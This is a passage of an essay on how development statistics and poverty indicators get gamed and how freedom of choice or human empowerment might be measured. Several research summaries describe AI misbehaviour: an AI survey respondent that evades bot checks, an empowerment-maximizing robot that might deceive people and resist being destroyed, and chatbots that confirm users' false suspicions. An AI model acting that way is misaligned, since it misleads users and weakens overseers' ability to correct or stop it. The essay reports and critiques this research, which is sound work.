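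Where the extra growth appears is further evidence. In the Harris School of Public Policy interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martínez says that autocracies inflate public investment and government consumption, which outsiders cannot verify, but leave trade figures alone. One country's exports are another's imports, so a false trade figure would not match the other country's records.

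Overstating economic growth also raises a country's HDI. After 20 years, an economy is 49% larger if it grows 2% a year and 70% larger if it grows 2.7%. For a country that starts with the same scores as the example used earlier to explain the HDI formula, this difference adds about 0.0075 to the index, almost as much as one more year of expected schooling.

Price statistics can distort poverty figures in a similar way. According to the Center for Global Development, Cameroon's official inflation figures implied that extreme poverty fell by 14 percentage points between 1996 and 2001, from 24.9% to 10.8%. Prices from household surveys implied a fall of just under 10 points. The gap may have been an honest difference in method, but a government that preferred the larger fall would have needed to adjust only one series.

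Night lights work as a check because governments have little reason to manipulate them. If donors started paying for brightness, a ministry could install street lamps along empty roads.

### The end of Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked 190 countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a business. Governments took the ranking seriously, and India's aimed to reach the top 50. In 2020 Bank employees reported irregularities in the data, and the Bank stopped publishing the index. A review found problems in the figures for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. China's rank in the 2018 edition should have been 85th, not 78th.

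The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In its 2021 report, the firm concluded that staff had changed China's data under pressure from aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, while the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital. Georgieva, who by then led the International Monetary Fund, denied this, and the Fund's board kept her on after its own review. The Bank abolished the index on the day it published the report.

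The changes came from inside the Bank, which compiled the ranking, so an audit of China's own records would not have revealed them. They came to light because employees complained. The Bank also had a structural conflict of interest, since it graded governments that it depended on for money.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters whether auditors depend on the companies they check. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors reported only 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for airborne particles, when 59% did. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants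 polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so the effect of each one is unknown.

### Scores just below the line

Households can also gain from false records. Colombia's Sisbén system, introduced in the 1990s, gave each household a score from 0 to 100 based on an interview about its housing, schooling, work and possessions. Households with scores below a cutoff, usually 47, qualified for benefits such as subsidized health insurance. In a 2011 paper, Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover plotted how many households had each score. Scores from honest interviews should form a fairly smooth curve, since nothing about poverty changes abruptly between 47 and 48. After the government gave local officials the scoring formula in the late 1990s, a sharp drop appeared at the cutoff, with too many households just below it. The drop was larger where elections for mayor were more closely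 contested, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports that the manipulation corresponded to 7% of Colombia's national health and social security budget. It also quotes Camacho and Conover's anecdotes about families who hid their belongings or borrowed children for the interview.

Looking for bunching is cheap because it needs no second survey, but it catches only people who change scores just enough to cross the cutoff. An official who knew about the test, or an AI system filling in the forms, could spread the false scores between 30 and 47 and leave a smooth curve.

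Asking about more possessions may not help. In an experiment that Björkegren and colleagues cite, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to seem poorer. Household surveys are therefore a good check on registers only if families don't think their answers will affect their benefits.

### A rule that expects people to game it

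Keeping the formula secret is the usual defence, but secrets leak, and people have a reasonable claim to know why they were refused help. Björkegren and colleagues propose a formula that a government could publish, because it already accounts for how people will respond to it. Computer scientists would call this problem adversarial Goodhart.

An ordinary formula weights each behaviour by how well it predicts poverty in data from people who had no reason to fake it. The new method also estimates what it costs people to fake each behaviour. Suppose a behaviour has weight *β*, so that the formula pays *β* for each unit of it, and faking *m* units costs a person ½*cm*², so that each unit costs more to fake than the last. The person gains most by faking *m* = *β*/*c* units, the point at which the next unit would cost as much as it pays. People therefore fake more when the weight is larger and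 less when faking costs more. The method chooses the weights that predict best after everyone has responded to them.

Faking does damage because some people fake more than others, so a formula that is easy to game rewards those with the most time or technical skill. If everyone faked by the same amount, the government could subtract it. Björkegren and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation chosen to show how badly ordinary methods can fail. In it, one behaviour predicts the right payment very well but is easy to fake, especially for some people.

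| Formula | Weight on the easily faked behaviour | Error if nobody games | Error once people game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 3.04 | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Regression, refitted once | 0.06 | 3.3 | 626 |
| Regression, refitted 1,000 times | 0.49 | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Manipulation-proof | 0.50 | 9.2 | 1.94 |
| Manipulation-proof, with wrong costs | 0.66 | 6.9 | 10.8 |

Refitting the formula whenever people learn to game it, as many companies do, eventually works almost as well here, but it would mean announcing a thousand bad formulas first. In the last row, the designers thought faking was twice as hard as it was and ignored links between behaviours, but the formula still did far better than ordinary regression.

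In the field experiment, 1,557 people in Kenya installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. To measure how hard each behaviour was to fake, the researchers paid randomly chosen participants to change one behaviour for a week, such as making more calls. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. Simple averages were easier to change than complicated statistics, such as how much the length of a person's calls varied.

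The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income or were intelligent. They told only some participants how the formula worked. Revealing an ordinary formula made its predictions 23% worse on average. With the manipulation-proof formula, the loss from revealing it was only about 8%.

That is a small drawback for a rule that people can read and challenge. The formula doesn't prevent all the waste, since people may still spend hours sending pointless texts. It also favours whatever is hard to fake, which may not be what matters most. In the simulation, the manipulation-proof formula is over 30 times less accurate than ordinary regression when nobody games it. Faking can also get easier. An AI agent that sends texts and places calls for its owner could make complicated phone habits almost as easy to imitate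 as simple ones, so a government would have to keep measuring how hard these habits are to fake.

### Survey answers that nobody gave

Independent surveys are the main check on registers, but AI can now produce convincing answers to them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, the questions survey companies use to catch bots and careless people. Its answers were also consistent with one another. For example, an invented retiree did not report taking small children to football.

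It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably not human, but 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific, itself a survey company, paid for the study and built the detector. Sean Westwood objected that outsiders could not verify the result because Prolific had not released the detector. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) note that Westwood also did not release the code for the AI respondent, and that nobody has shown such a system surviving for long on a platform that tracks its members' identities and devices. Two of these critics have ties to Prolific.

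The best evidence comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), which first gave a survey with 12 AI-detection tests to 211 people in person. Some of the tests were useless because many people failed them. On the five that worked, 2.4% of the people failed at least one, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, the best of seven online platforms, and 41% on Mechanical Turk. The other platforms ranged from about 9% to 20%. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in text. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question.

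Even a few suspect answers can change a result. When asked how ethical it is to use AI to fill in surveys, Mechanical Turk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 among the people tested in person. Removing the suspect responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person figure.

One expert who knew all the tests built an agent that was never caught. Zhang and colleagues find this only mildly worrying, because the agent cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. That is reassuring when the concern is people faking responses for the payment, but less so when the survey decides whether a government has met a target. At that price, 5,000 false interviews would cost about $31,000, very little compared with a national health budget.

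The surveys behind the MPI are harder to fake because interviewers visit people's homes, but interviewers sometimes invent answers to avoid the trip. In 2016 Noble Kuriakose and Michael Robbins looked for near-identical interviews in about a thousand international surveys and concluded that nearly one in five probably contained substantial fabrication, although the Pew Research Center argued that their test also flagged honest surveys. An interviewer with an AI model could invent a different, plausible family for every form, which a search for duplicates would miss, but a supervisor who revisited a random sample of homes would still discover the fabrication.

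### Poverty estimates without interviews

Statisticians estimate figures when surveys are missing, and they did so before modern AI. The World Bank's poverty figures for 2005 covered 39 African countries, but only 11 of them had comparable data for that year. The Bank extrapolated Botswana's figure from 1993 data.

Machine learning has made the estimates much more detailed. In 2016 Neal Jean and colleagues trained a model on satellite images and surveys from five African countries that explained up to 75% of the differences in living standards between places. In 2020 Togo used phone records and satellite images to choose who would receive emergency cash. Emily Aiken and colleagues estimated that this method missed 4% to 21% fewer of the poorest people than the government's other options, selecting by place or occupation, but 9% to 35% more than a full register of households would have. Togo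 had no such register and could not have built one during the pandemic.

These models are a sensible way to act quickly but a poor way to check whether a policy has worked. A model might learn from old surveys that villages with metal roofs are richer. If a government or AI system then has to lower the estimated poverty rate, it can hand out metal roofs, and the estimate will fall as though the families had also gained the schooling and income that used to go with such roofs. A statistics office can use a model to fill the gaps between surveys, but it still needs to survey families again to find out when the model has stopped being accurate.

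### Statistics offices under pressure

All of these checks need an organization that can afford to run them and is free to publish bad news. In 2010, only 12 of the African Union's 54 member countries had an autonomous statistics office, according to the Center for Global Development. The others worked under a ministry, often planning or finance. Many also relied on foreign money. Donors paid for 54% of the statistics budget in Tanzania and 36% in Kenya, and Ethiopia and Malawi planned to get more than 80% from abroad. Foreign funding can protect an office from its own government, but a decision in another country can then end a survey.

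Legal independence helps, but the United States shows its limits. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the unemployment and inflation figures, serves a fixed four-year term. In August 2025 President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after the bureau revised its employment figures for May and June sharply downwards. He accused the bureau of manipulating the data but offered no evidence. Such revisions are routine, because some employers reply late. *Federal Data Are Disappearing as Statistical Agencies Face Budget Cuts*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank critical of the administration, adds that a third of the bureau's senior posts were vacant and that the government had disbanded its panels of outside advisers. The firing changed no figures, but every later commissioner knows that publishing unwelcome ones can lead to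 dismissal.

Cancelling a survey hides bad results more completely than altering them. In September 2025 the US Department of Agriculture cancelled a three-decade-old annual survey of whether households can afford enough food, calling it redundant and politicized. Congress had just made the largest cuts ever to food assistance. Other surveys measure how many people receive that assistance, but none covers hunger in such detail for every state. That autumn, a government shutdown stopped the survey behind the unemployment rate, so the United States has no official rate for October 2025, the first gap since 1948.

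The most serious loss for the MPI was abroad, in the Demographic and Health Surveys, which supply many of its figures. The US Agency for International Development had funded the surveys since 1984, but the Trump administration ended the programme's contract in February 2025, while surveys were under way in many countries. The Gates Foundation later provided $25 million to finish some of them, but this did not replace the programme. Sandefur and Glassman had used the same surveys to expose the false vaccination and enrolment figures.

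The 2026 MPI includes new surveys from 13 of its 108 countries, according to UNDP. At that rate, each country would get a new survey about once every eight years. Ministries produce enrolment and vaccination figures every year, and officials judged by those figures may have left their posts before anyone visits a household to check.

Mexico still has its survey, but since it transferred CONEVAL's work to its statistics institute, a second institution no longer examines it. Where a survey is at risk, it first needs funding that doesn't depend on one donor. The Center for Global Development suggested in 2014 that governments pay for more of their own statistics, and that every donor project include a surcharge for data, perhaps 1%. A 1% surcharge on the $290 million that Gavi paid for vaccinated children would have raised $2.9 million, probably enough for at least one national household survey.

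## Measuring freedom of choice directly

Even an honest, well-funded household survey mostly records what people do, so it misses the options they had and did not take. Researchers can sometimes measure the options instead, as they do with discretionary time. If they could do this for freedom in general, attendance and turnout would not count, so an optimizer would have to give people real choices to raise the score, rather than force them into classrooms or polling stations. But researchers would first have to decide how to measure the freedom in a set of options.

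### Counting options

An obvious answer is to count the options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anyone who accepts three plausible conditions for comparing sets of options has to do exactly that:

- **Indifference between no-choice situations:** a person with only one option has the same freedom whatever that option is.
- **Strict monotonicity:** two different options give more freedom than either of them alone.
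- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them gives more freedom.

Suppose a commuter might travel by bus, train or bicycle. By the first condition, having only the bus is as good as having only the train. By independence, this stays true when the commuter also gets a bicycle, so bus and bicycle are as good as train and bicycle. Swapping one option at a time shows that any two pairs are equally good. By strict monotonicity, bus and train together are better than the train alone. Adding the bicycle to both sides then shows that three options are better than two. The same steps work for larger sets, so only the number of options matters.

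Pattanaik and Xu call counting a naive principle, and the theorem is most useful for working out which condition to reject. Independence is a good candidate, because a blue car adds a lot to the freedom of someone who could otherwise only take the train, but almost nothing to the freedom of someone who already has the same car in red. Counting ignores this difference, which would make it a poor target. An AI system scored on the number of jobs open to a person could raise its score by finding a thousand nearly identical vacancies in a few minutes.

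Sen rejected the first condition. In *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*, a 1990 reply to a collection that included the theorem, he argued that freedom depends on how much a person values her options. Three options she considers bad, awful and gruesome give her less freedom than three she considers good, excellent and superb.

This does not solve the problem of similar options, since a person may value both the red car and the blue one. Some economists have therefore tried to measure how diverse the options are. Suppose one worker can choose a week of 38, 39 or 40 hours, and another can choose 20 or 40. The first has more options, but the second has a much wider range. A measure that uses both number and range needs a rule for such conflicts and a way to measure the distance between options, which is easy for working hours but hard for careers or religions. Under several natural definitions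 of distance, no ranking can meet all the conditions that seem reasonable. A range is also easy to inflate, because offering both workers a 100-hour week would widen it without helping either.

### What a person might want

*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) reviews these approaches using the example of Jill, a new graduate whose favorite career is civil engineering. Under standard consumer theory, she would lose nothing if engineering were the only career open to her. Counting options has the opposite fault, since it ranks a dozen careers she would hate above engineering alone.

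Foster's third approach assumes that Jill doesn't yet know what she will want. One set of options gives her at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good whichever preferences she turns out to have. If she might come to prefer either engineering or teaching, having both gives her more freedom than having only one. Adding a job she would never choose gives her no more freedom, and neither does adding a second teaching job identical to the first. This approach deals with both objections to counting and explains why options people don't take still have value.

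But this approach leaves many sets unranked. If Jill might prefer either career, it can't be used to tell whether engineering alone gives her more freedom than teaching alone. The economist Kenneth Arrow filled these gaps by giving each possible preference a probability and averaging the value of the best option under each one. Foster points out that if every logically possible preference is equally likely, this method can reduce to counting options again. The result therefore depends heavily on which preferences someone considers possible and how likely they are.

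The gaps in the ranking may be worth keeping. Chamberlain (2021), in *The Capabilities Approach to Well-being*, argues that a measure that can always rank two situations, by trading one kind of capability against another, does not measure capability as Sen and Nussbaum understand it, though it may still be useful as a rough guide. If the ranking doesn't compare a school with a clinic, an AI system can't use it to choose between them. The system could leave such decisions to people and make only the changes that the ranking clearly counts as improvements.

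### Asking people what they can do

Health researchers have asked people more directly about their capabilities. The best-known questionnaire is ICECAP-A, which Hareth Al-Janabi, Terry Flynn and Joanna Coast published in 2012 after interviewing British adults about what matters in their lives. It has five questions, on stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment, each with four possible answers. The answers for autonomy range from being able to be completely independent to being unable to be at all independent. The researchers weighted the answers using a survey of the British public, so that a person with full capability scores 1 and one with none scores 0.

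Al-Janabi and colleagues tested the questionnaire in 2013 on 418 randomly chosen British adults. Scores differed between health and socioeconomic groups as the researchers had expected, but not between people in deprived areas and people elsewhere. The scores matched people's own sense of freedom slightly better than measures of health or happiness did. This is encouraging, but people's sense of freedom is also self-reported, so anything that distorts one answer could distort the other in the same way.

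Lowered expectations are the main worry. A woman who has never imagined living alone may sincerely say that she is completely independent. Some questions make such answers more likely. In a longer questionnaire based on Nussbaum's list, Paul Anand and colleagues ask whether health limits a person's daily activities compared with most people of the same age. In a village where most people over fifty have bad backs, someone that age with a bad back could truthfully answer no.

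Gary King and colleagues showed in 2004 how large the distortion can be. Their surveys asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese reported having more say than the Mexicans, although Mexicans had recently voted out a party that had governed for seven decades. The surveys also asked people to rate invented characters on the same scale. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of a character who lacked clean water, could not vote and suffered in silence. When the researchers compared people's answers about themselves with their ratings of the characters, the Mexicans ranked higher than the Chinese.

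Asking about invented characters corrects well for differences in how people use the scale, but not for options that people don't know about. An AI system could also raise the scores simply by persuading people that they are more independent, as it could with reported satisfaction.

### Empowerment in bits

AI researchers have tried to avoid self-reports by calculating people's options from a model of their surroundings. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment. It uses an idea from communications engineering, channel capacity, which is the most information that a signal can carry. Here the signal is a person's action and the message is the state of the world that follows:

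empowerment = the largest possible mutual information between the person's actions and the later state

Mutual information is how much the later state reveals about the action, and one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a woman can choose between four doors that lead to four different rooms, the room she ends up in reveals which door she chose, so she has 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the doors lead to the same room, only three results are distinguishable and she has about 1.6 bits. If a guard takes her to a random room whichever door she picks, she has 0 bits.

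An assistant could increase this number without knowing what she wants. But Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, object that the number doesn't measure whether people can achieve their goals. They instead propose a power metric, which measures how many different goals a person could attain. Heitzig and Potham (2026) develop this metric further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, citing Sen's capability approach as an inspiration.

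Their AI system, which they call a robot, starts with a list of possible goals, each of which is a set of states of the world that someone might want. For each goal, it estimates the probability that the person would attain it if she had that goal, discounted for delay. This estimate allows for her mistakes and for how other people would behave. Her power is then

power = log₂(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²)

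where *p*₁ is the probability for the first goal, and so on. A person who could attain any one of four goals with certainty has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Someone with eight goals, each attainable at even odds, has only log₂(8 × ¼) = 1 bit. Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability, since ten goals at 10% each add only as much to the sum as one goal at about 32%.

Unlike turnout or reported satisfaction, the metric does not depend on what people currently want, so a robot cannot raise it just by persuading someone to want less.

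However, when every goal is certain, the metric ranks people's situations by the number of goals, exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's theorem does. One of the axioms behind it treats all goals alike, so a choice of eight ice cream flavours is worth 3 bits, while being able to leave a violent husband or stay is worth only 1. Similar options again inflate the total if the list has separate goals for owning a red car and a blue car. Heitzig and Potham recognize that the goals could be badly chosen or set at the wrong level of detail. They mention that the robot could weight the goals by what it learns about people's actual aims. This would help with the ice cream example but bring back the risk that the robot influences those aims.

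### Whose power counts

The robot combines different people's power by adding up a penalty for each person, and it acts to keep the total low. In the 2025 paper's preferred setting, the penalty is one divided by the person's effective number of goals, which is the sum inside the logarithm. Someone who is certain to be able to achieve either of two goals adds ½ to the total, and someone with only one such goal adds 1, so the penalty grows quickly as people lose their last few choices.

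This gives people some protection. If two people have two goals each, their total penalty is 1. Taking one goal from the first person raises that person's penalty to 1, so no improvement for the second can bring the total back down to 1. But if a third person also has two goals, the total starts at 1.5. The robot could then lower it to 1 + ⅕ + ⅕ = 1.4 by leaving the first person with only one goal and giving the other two people five goals each.

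A stronger setting would prevent this particular trade, but some trade of this kind always becomes worthwhile if enough people gain from it. Nussbaum would reject any such trade that left someone below the threshold she sets.

### Menus, confirmations and commitments

Heitzig and Potham work out what the robot would do in several simple situations, assuming that it maximizes softly as a precaution against flaws in the metric. One result is that it would not overwhelm people with options. Suppose a woman choosing from a menu is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular one of the others. The formula in the 2026 paper gives these results:

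| Options on the menu | Chance that she gets what she wants | Power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 50 | 29% | 2.07 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.50 |

The robot would therefore offer about 19 options. A robot maximizing channel capacity would offer as many as it could. But even the menu of 19, which scores best, leaves the woman with something she didn't want almost half the time, and many people would surely prefer the menu of five. Raising the probabilities to a higher power than two would produce shorter menus. Cubing them would lead the robot to offer nine or ten options, and she would get what she wanted about 70% of the time.

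The robot would also ask for confirmation. In the paper's example, a person makes a mistake 10% of the time and values a result 1% less for each step it is delayed. If the robot obeys the first order, the person's discounted chance of getting the intended result is 0.89. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.96, because a mistaken order takes effect only if the person makes the same mistake twice. A second confirmation lowers it slightly, since the person may fail to confirm a correct order. If the person made mistakes only 1% of the time, the robot would do best to obey at once.

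Third, the robot would make binding commitments, for example by labelling its buttons and always doing what the labels say. The 2025 paper assumes that people plan for the worst action the robot has not ruled out, so each promise lets them plan with more confidence, which increases their power. Designers want all these behaviours from an assistant, and the robot would adopt them without a separate rule for each.

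### What the designers concede

The same calculations also produce much less welcome behavior. The robot might mislead people about one another if false beliefs would help them achieve more. For example, two villages that share a fishing ground may both overfish because each expects the other to. The robot could tell each village that the other had cut its catch, and both might end up with more fish and more options.

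The robot would also usually prevent people from destroying it, because it helps them reach their goals and so calculates that destroying it would permanently disempower them. It would normally let people pause it, unless it predicted that they would do so too often or lose too much power in the meantime.

The robot could also gain power faster than the people it serves. If it shares its research, some results may be too complicated for anyone else to use. Heitzig and Potham suggest that this may not matter as long as people become more powerful too. They also say it is unclear whether deception and refusing to be destroyed are undesirable, since the robot would do either only when doing so increases human power according to the metric.

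That defense is weak, because it assumes that the metric and the robot's model of the world are right. Heitzig and Potham themselves warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models and a kind of wishful thinking, especially about how people behave. If a robot overestimates how much it helps, it will also overestimate what people would lose if it were switched off, so people would be least able to stop it when they most needed to. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find such faults and propose remedies, such as penalizing the robot when people hold false beliefs about one another's behavior.

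### Assistants trained to empower

Most experiments so far have used small simulated worlds. Heitzig and Potham tested their metric in a grid where a locked door kept a simulated person from reaching a green square. The robot was not told the person's goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the metric alone can produce useful help, but the person's freedom in such a world is little more than the number of squares within reach.

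Others have tested versions of empowerment with real people. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues trained an assistant to help people steer a simulated lunar lander, using a simpler proxy for empowerment based on how widely the possible end states varied. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Evan Ellis and colleagues trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. The 18 people in their study preferred it to a standard assistant 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and they accepted a larger share of them. These results are promising, though in both studies the assistant helped only one person at a time.

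Giving one person a new option can harm another. Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, imagines Sona, who bought a car for $500 and offers it for $600 to Ravi, who values it at $900. If he buys it, he gains $300 and she gains $100. If he gets a gun, he can also take the car for nothing, in which case he gains $900 and she loses $500. The total gain is $400 either way, so an optimizer that used only the total would rate the robbery as highly as the sale.

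In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (first released as *When Empowerment Disempowers*), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested whether an assistant would unintentionally harm a bystander. They generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. Each grid contained an assistant, a user it was trained to help, and a bystander with its own goals. One version of the assistant maximized the user's empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and helped with that. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less influence over its own future than when the assistant acted at random.

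| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered when maximizing empowerment | Bystander disempowered when inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Sometimes the assistant got in the way, for instance by standing on the bystander's goal. In other layouts, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved it because that wouldn't have helped the user. A random assistant might have moved the box by chance, so some of the disempowerment in the table comes from the assistant failing to help.

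The two objectives differed significantly only for the two most capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because its movements interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment-maximizing assistant expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to freeze it. Its better result may therefore be partly due to how it predicted the bystander, not only to its objective.

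An obvious remedy is to also count the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant disempowered the bystander, giving both people equal weight increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals, and the assistant had to know which actions the bystander could take. Heitzig and Potham's robot would need to know this about everyone it might affect.

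### Disempowerment in real conversations

Having many options does not give a person freedom of choice if someone else decides which one she takes. Foster separates a person's opportunities from the process of choosing, which others can corrupt by removing options, distorting her preferences or choosing for her. A power metric is much better at detecting removed options than at detecting distorted preferences or choices made for her.

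Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that AI was distorting the process in ordinary use. The study, led by Anthropic researchers, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. The aim was to find conversations that might give people false beliefs about reality, replace their own moral judgments, or lead them to act against their values. In a validation test, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

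Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. When moderate cases are included, at least one of the three risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

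False beliefs usually came from an assistant agreeing with what people already suspected. Some users described ordinary coincidences as signs that family members or governments were following them, and the assistant confirmed their suspicions. In other conversations, it told people that their partner was abusive or a narcissist, or it wrote their romantic messages word for word and told them when to send them. Some people who sent such messages regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

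There was evidence of people adopting false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and of people acting against their values in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because a person who regrets a message may never come back to tell the chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 interactions that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of risk, interactions with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average when people had acted against their values, probably because many said they regretted it, but above average when people had adopted false beliefs. User ratings therefore seem to be a useful warning only once people have noticed that something is wrong.

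The ratings are limited evidence because only some users give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The share of rated conversations with these risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could reflect changes in the models, in who gave ratings, or in how openly they talked.

Developers often train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the assistant on that model's scores rather than on raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested such a model on 360 invented prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering answers. Picking the answer it scored highest out of as many as 32 barely changed how often the answers were disempowering. Ordinary training may therefore not encourage these answers, but it can't be relied on to remove them.

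Rewarding an assistant for increasing a person's power would not necessarily prevent disempowerment. If a shy man is more likely to get a date when the assistant writes all his messages, his power goes up, even if he later feels that someone else was doing the talking. Sharma and colleagues would count him as disempowered if the messages did not reflect his values, although he could still have written his own. Nussbaum's capability of practical reason, which includes planning one's own life, partly supports their view. But people can also delegate willingly and be glad they did, and a transcript rarely shows whether they did.

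## Choosing indicators and limiting how hard they are optimized

Nobody can yet measure freedom directly for a whole country, so governments and developers will keep using indicators. They can at least choose indicators that are harder to game and limit how hard a person or an AI system optimizes them.

### The UN's 31 indicators

In May 2026 the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, a panel of 14 experts, proposed a dashboard, a set of figures that countries would publish side by side without combining them. Its 31 indicators fall into four groups:

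- foundational principles (5), such as deaths in armed conflict and violence by intimate partners
- current wellbeing (14), such as healthy life expectancy, homicides and loneliness
- equity and inclusion (6), such as the wealth share of the richest 1% and the MPI
- sustainability and resilience (6), such as trust in other people and the state of natural assets

The group limited the dashboard to outcomes. For education, it counts children who reach a minimum level in reading and mathematics, while the HDI counts years of schooling. Adding absent pupils to a register would not raise the dashboard's figure. A few indicators, though, are closer to means than outcomes. One is the share of rural people who live within two kilometres of an all-season road, which a government could raise by building roads that lead to no school or clinic.

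The dashboard also mixes objective and subjective measures. Its security indicators, for example, include both the homicide rate and the share of people who feel safe walking alone after dark. If police recorded murders as accidents, the reported homicide rate would fall, but people probably would not feel safer. A persuasive AI system could instead make people feel safer on streets that were as dangerous as before.

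The group wants countries to publish each indicator's known limitations and any breaks in the series. Mexico would then have published the changes in the survey questions next to the health figures they affected. But several indicators are two to four years out of date, and only 18% of countries have figures on whether people were satisfied with their last use of a public service.

The group's report does not discuss gaming. It comes closest when it calls for academics and campaigners to do their own analyses where governments "may have real or perceived conflicts of interest". Yet it recommends that governments use the dashboard in budgets and that international lenders consider it when allocating cheap loans to poorer countries, which would give governments more reason to game the figures. Depending on the lenders' rules, a government could gain by looking either better or worse than it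 is. Gavi's experience of paying for vaccinations based on governments' own records makes not discussing gaming a serious omission.

One remedy that takes little effort is what Manheim calls pre-gaming. Before adopting an indicator, its designers imagine how someone would cheat on it and change the indicator or its rules to prevent that. A capable AI model could help by listing the easiest ways to raise each of the 31 figures without improving anyone's life.

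### No agreement on a headline number

The expert group also discussed combining the dashboard into one or more headline indices but could not agree on any. Its report describes two possibilities, the simpler of which adjusts household disposable income per person for inequality. The adjustment would raise the scores of countries more equal than a fixed reference level and lower the scores of less equal ones. The data already exist for many countries, but the index would leave out health and schooling.

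The second option would also lower a country's score if it fell short of a benchmark, such as the world median, in health, environmental quality or other areas. This would be a flawed target because extra income would always raise the score, but better health would count only up to the benchmark. An optimizer in a country above the benchmark could let life expectancy fall to the benchmark in exchange for a small rise in income.

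The group would like the weights in this index to reflect people's own preferences. One method it mentions is to estimate how strongly each area of life is associated with life satisfaction. But people who have adapted to poor health, like the disabled man in Sen's example, may report being satisfied, so this method could give health too little weight.

Governments are divided too. The United Nations (2026) reports that a September paper drawing on more than 160 submissions found some support for having no headline number, some for having a few, and some for a single index. Negotiations on a General Assembly resolution are due to follow. Mexico has mapped 21 of the 31 indicators.

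### A small set of counting measures

Seven months before the UN group reported, Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025), in *Beyond GDP*, proposed a small set of indices based on the MPI's counting method. The set would include the existing global MPI, a version with higher standards for better-off places, and a separate poverty index for each country. Each country would eventually also have a wellbeing index modelled on Bhutan's.

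Alkire and Foster judge measures by eight criteria, including clarity, relevance to policy and whether a measure shows the same person's situation in several areas at once. They conclude that counting measures meet all eight, while dashboards and composite indices like the HDI fall short on several. Their assessment is not independent, because they invented the counting method.

Counting measures have two advantages as targets. They set a minimum standard for each person, so one person's three doctorates cannot make up for another who never went to school. They also let a person miss some of the standards and still count as not poor, or as doing well. An optimizer could therefore reach a perfect score without forcing schooling or a bank account on every last person who didn't want it. However, the measures make the same allowance for people who missed a standard because they had no choice.

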